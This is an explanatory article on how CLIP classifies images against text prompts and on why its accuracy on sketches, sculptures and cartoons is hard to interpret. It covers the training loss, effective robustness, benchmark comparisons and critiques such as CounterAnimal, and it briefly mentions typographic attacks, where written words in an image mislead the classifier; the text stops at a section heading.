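# Zero-shot image classification with text prompts, and why it fails on some renditions of objects

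## How CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision system that OpenAI released in January 2021. It labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions and picking the closest one. The AI news site The Decoder reported an example from OpenAI's researchers in which CLIP picked "apple" from a list of object names when shown a photograph of an apple. With a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the same apple, it picked "iPod". Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, in which someone places written words in an image and the classifier names what the words mean instead of the object shown.

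The error is odd because CLIP recognises sketches, cartoons and statues far better than earlier classifiers did. It also matters in practice, because CLIP has become a standard component. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP is used in image search, image generation and chat models that accept pictures, and in fields such as healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation.

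Most image classifiers before CLIP chose from a fixed list of categories. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, learns from 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes and can give only those 1,000 answers. Adding a class requires new labelled pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* to avoid this step by learning from the text that people already attach to images online.

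### Training on images and captions

OpenAI gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To make the collection broad, Radford and colleagues compiled 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They describe the pairs as unfiltered. OpenAI has not released the collection, so outsiders cannot check how many drawings of dogs or photographs with legible labels it contains.

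An early version of CLIP used a language model to predict each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler model that predicted which words a caption contains, in any order. Switching to the easier task of choosing which caption belongs to which image made learning another four times as efficient. This task is called "contrastive" because the model only has to tell the right caption from the wrong ones, without writing one itself.

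CLIP consists of two neural networks trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called *embeddings*. CLIP compares two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because CLIP first rescales every embedding to length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

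Each training step uses a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. The encoders embed all the images and all the captions, and the system computes the cosine for every combination of the two, about 1.07 billion in all. Only 32,768 of these combinations are real pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s$ for a positive number, the scale. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is then, in a form that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out:

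$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Both fractions use the *softmax*, a function that raises $e$ to the power of each score in a list and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the true image for caption $i$, out of all the images. The logarithm and the minus sign turn high probabilities into a low loss. The loss is symmetric because it averages over the two directions.

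With three image-caption pairs, the similarities would form a three-by-three table, with a row for each image, a column for each caption, and the real pairs on the diagonal. The loss is low when each diagonal entry is much higher than the other entries in its row and column. Training gradually adjusts the two encoders to produce embeddings for which this holds.

The scale is necessary because cosines have such a narrow range. Suppose $s$ were 1, and an image had a cosine of 1 with its own caption and −1 with the other 32,767, the best result possible. The softmax would still give the true caption a probability of only about 0.02%. CLIP therefore learns $s$ along with everything else. It starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. (They state the starting value as a temperature of 0.07; the temperature is $1/s$.)

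For each image, the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, but sometimes another caption also fits. A batch of this size may well contain several photos of golden retrievers with interchangeable captions. Zhai and colleagues concede that the assumption is noisy, but practitioners accept it.

The formula scores an image embedding by how well it singles out one caption among 32,768, without referring to objects. Anything visible can help with that: the animal, the pencil-drawing style, the location, or printed words that the caption repeats. Radford and colleagues report that digitally rendered text is common in the training images, and CLIP learned to read it even though reading was not a set task.

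### The encoders

The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It converts the caption to lower case, splits it into at most 76 word pieces, and takes the embedding from the last position, which holds an end-of-text marker.

OpenAI trained eight image encoders of two designs. Studies of CLIP's inner workings use different vocabulary depending on which design they examine.

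Five of the eight CLIP models are ResNets (residual networks). A ResNet slides small filters across the picture, then slides more filters across the results, and repeats this through dozens of stages called *layers*. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. Its output, the activation, is a number that rises when the pattern the unit responds to appears in the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last layers of these networks and describes *multimodal neurons*, units that respond to the same concept in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. The paper mostly studies RN50x4, a ResNet that uses roughly four times the computation of the standard ResNet-50. In all CLIP ResNets, a final step pools the activations from every position in the picture into one vector. The paper points out that this step is necessary because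 the contrastive loss requires one vector per image, and that it discards the spatial layout.

The other three encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. The best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then adds one more vector, the *class token*, which does not represent any patch. Every layer contains several *attention heads*, parallel units that move information between these vectors. For each vector, a head computes how much to take from every other vector and adds the resulting mixture to it. After the last layer, the model computes the image embedding from the class token alone. Anything in the picture, such as a dog's muzzle or a word on a sign, can therefore affect the classification only if attention heads carry information about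 it into the class token, directly or through other patches.

### From a list of classes to an answer

*Zero-shot classification* means sorting images into classes that are named only in text, with no labelled training images for the task. The encoders do not change at all. The procedure reuses what they learned about matching images with captions:

1. Write a sentence for each class with a *prompt template*, a sentence with a gap for the class name, such as "A photo of a {label}."
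2. Embed each sentence with the text encoder. For a given list of classes this has to happen only once.
3. Embed the picture with the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence.
5. Multiply the cosines by the scale and apply the softmax.

The class with the highest probability is the answer. Writing $w_k$ for the embedded sentence of class $k$ and $x$ for the embedded picture, with $K$ classes in the list:

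$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\,x\cdot w_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{s\,x\cdot w_l}}$$

The prompt is a sentence rather than a bare class name because captions on the web are rarely one word long, and careful wording adds a few percentage points of accuracy. With such prompts, the best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples. Radford and colleagues compare CLIP with Visual N-Grams, an earlier zero-shot system from 2017 that reached 11.5%, but they caution that CLIP also had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training computation.

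The formula for $p_k$ has the form of a linear classifier, which keeps one vector of weights per class, takes the dot product of each with the image's features, and picks the class with the largest result. Those weights are normally learned from labelled images, but CLIP uses the embedded sentences instead, so the text encoder produces a new set of weights for each new list of class names. Radford and colleagues call the text encoder a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another. Each training batch can also be seen as a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each defined by a caption and having a single example image.

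Linearity also makes it easy to see what decides between two classes. The answer "dog" beats "cat" exactly when

$$x\cdot(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) > 0$$

so all that matters is how far the image embedding lies along one direction, the difference between the two sentence embeddings. Fur, a cartoon outline and the letters D-O-G can all push it the same way. There is no separate term for what the picture shows and what is written in it, and if the image encoder has mixed the two, nothing at this stage can pull them apart.

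### A worked example

The cosines below are invented for a clean photograph of a dog, with no writing in it, and three candidate classes. The scale is 100, the highest value that CLIP's training allowed.

| Prompt | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Exponential, relative to dog | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 27 | 1 | about 95% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 24 | 0.050 | about 5% |
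| A photo of a bird. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0009 | about 0.1% |

The 95% comes from a small difference in angle. A cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees and a cosine of 0.24 to about 76, so the picture is far from all three sentences and only slightly closer to the one about the dog. With $s = 10$, the same cosines would give the same ranking, but the probabilities would be 45%, 33% and 22%. A high probability from CLIP thus reflects small differences in cosine that the scale has greatly magnified, and it is a mistake to read it as confidence in the ordinary sense.

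Small shifts in cosine similarity can therefore reverse the answer. If a change to the picture lowers the cosine for "dog" from 0.27 to 0.25 and raises the one for "cat" from 0.24 to 0.26, the result becomes 73% cat and 27% dog. A typographic attack can thus succeed when the written word moves the image embedding slightly towards the class it names, even if the object still influences the embedding.

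The answer also depends on the list of classes. If "dog" is removed, the softmax gives "cat" 98% for the same photograph, because the probabilities of the remaining classes must add up to 1. If "wolf" is added instead, with a cosine of 0.28, the probability of "dog" drops from 95% to 27%. The procedure has no built-in way to answer "none of these". Radford and colleagues count this among CLIP's main limitations and contrast CLIP with a captioning system, which could produce an answer that isn't on the list. This also makes test results harder to interpret, because a misleading word can win outright only when some class on the list lies close to it.

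Later encoders of the same type keep most of this method. SigLIP, introduced by Zhai and colleagues, replaces the softmax in training with a sigmoid loss, which treats each image-caption combination as a separate yes-or-no question instead of scoring it relative to others in the batch. At test time, users typically still apply a softmax over the candidate classes, according to *BiCLIP* (2026). *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual successor with better zero-shot accuracy at every model size. SigLIP models still compare image and text embeddings, and *SCAM* (2025), which evaluates encoders of this kind on photographs containing misleading words, finds that such words still shift their predictions.

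### What "zero-shot" does and does not mean

In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to mean recognising kinds of object that never occurred in training. Radford and colleagues use it more loosely, for performance on a *dataset* the model has not trained on. CLIP gets no labelled examples for the task, but its 400 million training images may well have included pictures of the same objects, with captions that name them.

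Radford and colleagues asked five volunteers to sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, without sample pictures or internet searches. The volunteers averaged 54%, and CLIP scored 93.5%. People often write breed names under pictures of their pets, so CLIP's training data probably included far more captioned pictures of breeds such as the Leonberger than the volunteers had seen. The result is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is better than people at recognising unfamiliar animals.

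Some of the test pictures may themselves have been in CLIP's training set. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The largest accuracy gain they could trace to overlap was 0.6 percentage points, on a dataset of birds. They could not establish how many duplicates the detector had missed among the 400 million training images, though the figures would have to be badly off to matter much. The detector finds only near-copies, so a test sketch of a banana can pass as new even if it resembles many banana sketches that CLIP saw in training.

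CLIP does worse when that resemblance is missing. On MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy, less than a simple linear classifier that works on the raw pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched the training data, they found almost nothing that looked like MNIST. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning, and gets around it by training on so much data that most test images resemble some of the training images. They also report that they repeatedly consulted labelled validation sets, often with thousands of examples, while developing the system, so labels influenced the design even though the training never used them.

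A *linear probe* helps locate the cause of a failure. The researcher freezes the image encoder and, instead of using text prompts, fits a linear classifier to the encoder's features for a set of labelled pictures. Zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier, and differs mainly in that its weights come from the text encoder. If the probe succeeds where the prompts fail, the image encoder has captured the distinction between the classes, but the weights from the text encoder don't reflect it. If both fail, the features probably lack the distinction or hold it in a form that no linear classifier can use.

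On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, a probe trained on the full set of labels beat the prompts by 10 to 25 points, so classifying with prompts misses much of the information that the image encoder captures. Averaged over 20 datasets, a probe needed four labelled examples per class to match zero-shot classification, and did worse with fewer. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is because a single photograph contains many things and doesn't show which one is meant, whereas a prompt names it.

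### Renditions

A *rendition* is a depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph of it, such as a sketch, cartoon, sculpture, toy or painting. For a classifier trained only on photographs, renditions are a *distribution shift*, which means that the test images differ in kind from the training images. It is less clear how much of a shift they are for CLIP, because its training images come from a broad collection of web images that probably includes many drawings and statues.

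In a March 2021 post, OpenAI reported that CLIP only matched a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but outperformed existing vision systems on hard test sets including ImageNet Rendition and ImageNet Sketch. The photograph result matters because a model that does better on photographs usually does better on sketches too, so a raw score on sketches reflects both general skill and any special tolerance for unusual depictions. *Effective robustness* measures that tolerance as the accuracy on shifted images, such as sketches, beyond what the model's accuracy on ordinary test images predicts.

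## Accuracy on sketches, sculptures and cartoons in benchmark tests

The people who collected images for ImageNet were told to include only photographs, not paintings or drawings. A few classes, such as "triceratops", ended up with many renditions anyway, but a classifier trained on ImageNet still learns almost entirely from photographs. Researchers later built two test sets, ImageNet-R (for "renditions") and ImageNet-Sketch, to measure how well such classifiers recognize other depictions of the same objects. Both sets predate CLIP and provide most of the evidence that it handles renditions unusually well.

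### Building the test sets

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of objects from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They searched mainly on Flickr for a class name plus a style word, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculpture, tattoo, toy and video game. Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers selected the images that showed the named object. Graduate students then checked the remaining images by hand and removed those with a wrong label or multiple labels.

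The choice of the 200 classes made the test easier in some respects. Hendrycks and colleagues favoured classes with many renditions, and strawberries are easier to find than radiators. They also wanted mistakes to be glaring, and did not want annotators to have to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes with 50 images each. Its creators searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name and accepted only black-and-white results. They fetched 100 images per class and manually deleted those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some of the 50,000 images are near-duplicates.

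AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, was the first model tested on the set and classified 12% of the images correctly. It mistook a stethoscope for a hook, a tricycle for a safety pin and an Afghan hound for a mop. The paper conjectures that AlexNet made these mistakes because it responds to local patterns, such as a curve or a patch of strands, and misses the overall shape.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues added line drawings to ImageNet-R from an earlier collection, very probably ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. The two sets are therefore not fully independent tests of a model.

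Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are also not directly comparable, mainly because the model chooses from a different number of classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that evaluators restrict the model's predictions on ImageNet-R to its 200 classes. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model chooses among all 1,000. Random guessing would get 0.5% right on ImageNet-R and 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a shorter list also leaves fewer wrong classes for the model to pick. The effect is large on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% right on the full ImageNet test, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% for one on photographs of the 200 classes alone.

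ImageNet-R includes plush toys and sculptures, which have colour, shading and volume, whereas ImageNet-Sketch has only black-and-white drawings. If a model scores 30 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R, the difference could come from the longer list of classes, the finer distinctions between them or the drawings.

A third set, ObjectNet, is a useful control because it contains photographs of everyday objects in a variety of scenes. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. If CLIP's advantage came only from recognising drawings, it should largely disappear on ObjectNet.

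### CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet score

In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared their best model, ViT-L/14@336px, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. They chose this ResNet because both models classify 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The last column of the table gives results from a later experiment, in which they trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels.

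| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Change in CLIP after fitting to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs in varied scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | −3.8 |
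| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | −1.9 |

CLIP and the ResNet are equally accurate on photographs, but on ImageNet-R CLIP classifies 89% of images correctly and the ResNet 38%. On ImageNet-Sketch, their accuracies are 60% and 25%. For comparison, the best training method that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on a ResNet-50, which combined two ways of distorting the training photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%.

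CLIP leads by almost 40 points on ObjectNet, more than on ImageNet-Sketch, although ObjectNet contains no drawings. Its lead is under 6 points on ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed ImageNet's collection procedure. Part of what helps CLIP with renditions therefore probably also helps it with photographs unlike those in ImageNet.

The ImageNet-A row deserves little weight. Its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that classifiers weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on this set. Above that level, every additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. They conclude that such filtering can produce a test that is hard mainly for the models used to build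 it.

CLIP's errors on ImageNet-Sketch are difficult to interpret. It misclassifies 40% of the sketches, but it also misclassifies 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so many of the errors may have little to do with drawing. A black-and-white sketch may not contain enough detail to distinguish two terrier breeds. In one example from Radford and colleagues, CLIP assigns "barn" a probability of 80% for a sketch of a barn, followed by "church", "threshing machine", "sawmill" and "prison". Mistaking a barn for a church is a different kind of failure from mistaking a hound for a mop, but accuracy counts them equally. The ImageNet-R score averages over tattoos, origami, toys and paintings, so it could hide poor performance on one style.

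*From What to How* (2025) offers a finer breakdown of errors, though for ImageNet classes in general. It traces CLIP's confident predictions back to components inside the network and flags those that contribute more to a class than expected. People then inspected the flagged components and identified over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- class names with two meanings, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine)
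- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- writing in the image
- visual features that merely tend to accompany the object

None of the four is specific to drawings, and two concern the wording of the class name. Some errors that look like failures to recognise a rendition may well have the same cause.

### Effective robustness

The comparison with the ResNet-101 works because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet. For other models, effective robustness adjusts for differences in ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues developed this measure from a survey of 204 ImageNet classifiers, including 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, without special techniques to improve robustness.

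Two imaginary models show why a measure of robustness needs to account for accuracy on the ordinary test. One scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted test, a loss of 5 points. The other scores 90% and 76%, a loss of 14 points. A ranking by shifted score would put the second model first because it is better at ordinary photographs.

In the survey, a standard model's accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted its accuracy on shifted images well. Taori and colleagues use this regularity as a baseline. Let $x$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, and $\beta(x)$ the accuracy on the shifted test that one would expect of a standard model with that $x$. The expected value comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models only, after transforming all accuracies:

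$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$ are the slope and height of the line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then its actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the expected one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, is an increase of 0.75 on the logit scale, while a rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of 0.41. Taori and colleagues chose this transformation because it gave the best straight-line fits.

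Suppose that standard models with 70% accuracy on ImageNet score 20% on sketches, and that those with 80% score 30%. These figures are invented, but they produce a realistic line, with $w = 1$ and $b = -2.23$. A model with 76.2% on ImageNet has a logit of 1.16, so its expected logit on sketches is $1.16 - 2.23 = -1.07$, or 25.5% accuracy. The real ResNet-101 scored 25.2%. CLIP scored 60.2%, so its effective robustness relative to this line would be 34.7 points.

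The real figure should be close to that, because a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet is a standard model and ought to lie near the line. The difference between the two models, 35.0 points, is therefore a fair estimate of $\rho$ on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R the same subtraction gives 51.2 points. This is a rougher estimate, because the ordinary test for ImageNet-R should contain photographs of the same 200 classes, whereas the two models tie on the full set of 1,000.

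Before CLIP, the highest effective robustness Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R was 29.1 points, for a model trained on far more data than ImageNet. The highest among models trained only on ImageNet was 22.7 points, for a network hardened against adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Such hardening usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Because a model can have high effective robustness despite low accuracy, Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set caused by a modification.

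Effective robustness treats accuracy on ImageNet photographs as a neutral measure of general skill. This is reasonable if every model in the comparison was trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not. ImageNet's test photographs resemble the ResNet's training data more closely than CLIP's. The two models may therefore differ in general skill even if their ImageNet scores are equal, and that difference could account for some of CLIP's measured robustness to renditions. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure "single-ID" because it relies on a single in-distribution test set, and fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on a collection of captioned images.

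### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

To test how learning from ImageNet affects CLIP, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the dataset's labelled training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with roughly three years of progress in the field. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Average accuracy across the study's seven shifted sets fell slightly, and CLIP's advantage in effective robustness almost vanished.

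The encoder did not change in this experiment, so every feature that had helped CLIP recognise a sketch was still available. Only the class weights changed, and they now came from photographs instead of prompts. The fitted weights probably rely partly on features that distinguish classes in ImageNet photographs but are missing from drawings, such as the texture of fur or a typical background. Radford and colleagues raise the possibility that the gain came from exploiting such correlations, but say they have no confident answer.

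The fitted CLIP classifier loses much more effective robustness than accuracy on sketches. On the invented line from the previous example, a model with 85.4% on ImageNet should get 38.5% of sketches right. The fitted classifier gets 57.4%, so its effective robustness is 18.9 points, down from 34.7. Only 2.8 of the 15.8 points lost come from lower accuracy on sketches, a fairly small loss for someone who only cares how many sketches the system gets right. The other 13 points come from the higher sketch accuracy expected of a model that does better on photographs.

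The rising expectation is only part of the explanation. Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to small numbers of labelled photographs, from one to 128 per class. With 16 per class, the fitted classifier matched the prompts on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. At equal ImageNet accuracy the expectation is the same, so the weights learned from photographs must transfer less well than those from the text encoder. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images of each class by how strongly they show features that usually accompany the object, and compares a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. It found that fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen encoder reduced effective robustness on this measure too.

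Wortsman and colleagues proposed a repair later in 2021. They average the weights of the zero-shot model and the model tuned to ImageNet, and found that the result can keep most of the gain on ImageNet without giving up the accuracy on shifted images. For a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, it is easy to see what averaging does. Write $w_k^{\text{text}}$ for the weights of class $k$ from the prompt, $w_k^{\text{fit}}$ for those learned from photographs, and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1. For an image embedding $x$, the score of class $k$ becomes

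$$x\cdot\left[(1-\alpha)\,w_k^{\text{text}} + \alpha\,w_k^{\text{fit}}\right] = (1-\alpha)\,x\cdot w_k^{\text{text}} + \alpha\,x\cdot w_k^{\text{fit}}$$

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose that, for a certain sketch, the prompts favour the right class over its closest rival by 2 units, and the fitted weights favour the rival by 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the right class wins by 0.5. If the prompts are wrong by 1 unit on some photograph and the fitted weights are right by 3, the right class wins by 1. The average gets both images right, though each set of weights alone misses one of them. This works as long as the two sets make different mistakes and the wrong one is usually wrong by a smaller margin.

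If the tuning also changed the encoder, the equation no longer holds, because the layers of a deep network are not linear. Whether averaging helps then has to be tested by experiment. In either case, the repair suggests that a model can learn from ImageNet's labels and still keep CLIP's accuracy on renditions, and that the losses in the 2021 experiment came from replacing the text-derived weights entirely.

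### Do these tests favour CLIP?

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) objects that researchers designed the ImageNet variants to test ImageNet models. A *spurious feature* is something that often appears with an object without being part of it, such as snow around a polar bear. Test sets that break ImageNet's correlations between objects and such features will cause errors in models that learned those correlations. CLIP learned from other data and probably picked up other correlations, which these sets leave intact. CLIP's training data may also include the kinds of image that the variants contain.

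This objection applies to some test sets more than others. It applies fully to ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because an ImageNet model misclassified them. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were collected using search terms and human checks, without filtering by model errors. The objection still has some force there, because renditions differ clearly from the training data of ImageNet models but may not differ from CLIP's. In that case, CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R accurately measures how well it recognises renditions, but is weak evidence that it would cope with kinds of image absent from its training data.

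Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test set of animal photographs, to find a shift that is hard for CLIP. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per species from iNaturalist, a site for sharing nature observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran one CLIP-type model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M collection, and kept the classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, they labelled photographs "easy" if they had the background where the model was most accurate and "hard" if they had the one where it was least accurate. The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

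For polar bears, the model's accuracy fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass, and for vultures from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models, including OpenAI's, also lost accuracy on the hard group. Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet models lost less accuracy, and conclude that CLIP does not always generalise better.

Their figures support a weaker version of this claim. CLIP models often have lower accuracy than ImageNet models even on the easy photographs, so this comparison also needs to be corrected for general skill. The table pairs models from their results that have almost the same accuracy on those photographs. The last two rows show the two models from OpenAI's 2021 comparison.

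| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 |
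| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | OpenAI's | 86.4% | 73.1% | 13.2 |

At matched accuracy, CLIP ranges from level with the ImageNet models to 5 points behind. OpenAI's best model beats the ResNet-101 by 5 points on both the hard and the easy photographs. So CLIP lacks the advantage of 35 to 50 points on the hard photographs that it has on renditions, but it has no comparable disadvantage.

CounterAnimal also has a selection bias like ImageNet-A's, but in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues chose its classes and backgrounds because a CLIP model did badly on them. They say this was intentional, and they leave out that model's architecture and training data when they analyse the effect of scale. The model used for selection has the largest drop, 30.2 points, compared with 23.5 for OpenAI's model of the same size. Other CLIP models may share enough of its weaknesses to be at a disadvantage relative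 to ImageNet models.

Later work disputes that the backgrounds are the cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separates the object from its surroundings and finds that, for some strong CLIP models, the gap between the two groups stays nearly the same, at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks regions of the picture to see which ones affect the prediction, and attributes the errors to changes of viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. This is plausible for the vultures. Sorting their photographs by background also sorts them by posture, because a vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, and one in a tree is usually perched.

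*From What to How* finds CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual features, but less robust to ambiguous names and to writing in the image. It measures how well a model's score for a class separates true examples from misleading ones, rather than how much accuracy drops on a new background. The two kinds of result need not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that CLIP is generally worse than other classifiers at ignoring irrelevant features.

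The more durable argument in *A Sober Look* is about the training objective. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with linear encoders and two features, one for the object and one for the background. They prove that if the background is prominent and nearly always appears with a particular caption, contrastive training will align the background with that caption, and the model will make many errors once the association breaks. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on images of nine classes of object, with each class appearing against one particular background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, training with CLIP's contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training, even if the captions had mentioned the background colour. CLIP's accuracy on renditions is therefore unlikely to come from the contrastive loss alone.

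### What the scores leave open about causes

OpenAI's best CLIP model and the ResNet-101 differ in the amount and content of their training data, the use of captions or fixed labels, the design of the encoder, the loss and the source of the class weights. The 51-point gap on ImageNet-R therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the large and varied dataset or the use of language could explain CLIP's robustness, whether or not the classification is zero-shot.

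The fitting experiment keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the class weights. Changing the source of the weights shifts accuracy on renditions by a few points. Even with weights fitted to photographs, CLIP classifies about 84% of ImageNet-R correctly, so most of its advantage over the ResNet must lie in the encoder's features. The experiment does not show how the encoder acquired those features.

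In the survey by Taori and colleagues, the models with the best results on renditions were trained on a billion Instagram images or on 300 million images collected by Google. Quantity alone is evidently not enough, because several networks trained on large collections, including one of 100 million Flickr images, had an effective robustness close to zero or below it. Taori and colleagues warn that the larger collections may contain renditions, and that without knowing how many, one cannot tell whether a model has generalised from photographs to drawings or has simply learned from drawings. The same doubt applies to CLIP's unreleased training data, and settling it requires training new models on collections with known contents.

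Changing how a network recognises objects can also change which images it gets right while leaving its accuracy almost the same. The paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch compared the original AlexNet with a version trained to rely less on local patterns. They scored 12.0% and 13.1% respectively, but the original was right on 1,098 sketches that the new version missed, and the new version was right on 1,617 that the original missed.

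CLIP can classify a picture correctly by reading text in it instead of recognising the object. Cartoons, posters and educational drawings often include the name of the thing they show, and the published descriptions of how ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were built mention no step for removing such images. If a sketch of a barn has the word "barn" underneath, a correct answer doesn't show whether CLIP recognised the building or read the label.

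## How the wording of prompts and class names changes the answer

In zero-shot classification, the text encoder computes the class weights from the prompts, so rewording a prompt or class name changes the classifier. Better wording improves accuracy by a few points on photographs and by about as much on renditions, but the gain on renditions depends more on which words the prompts contain.

### Ambiguous class names

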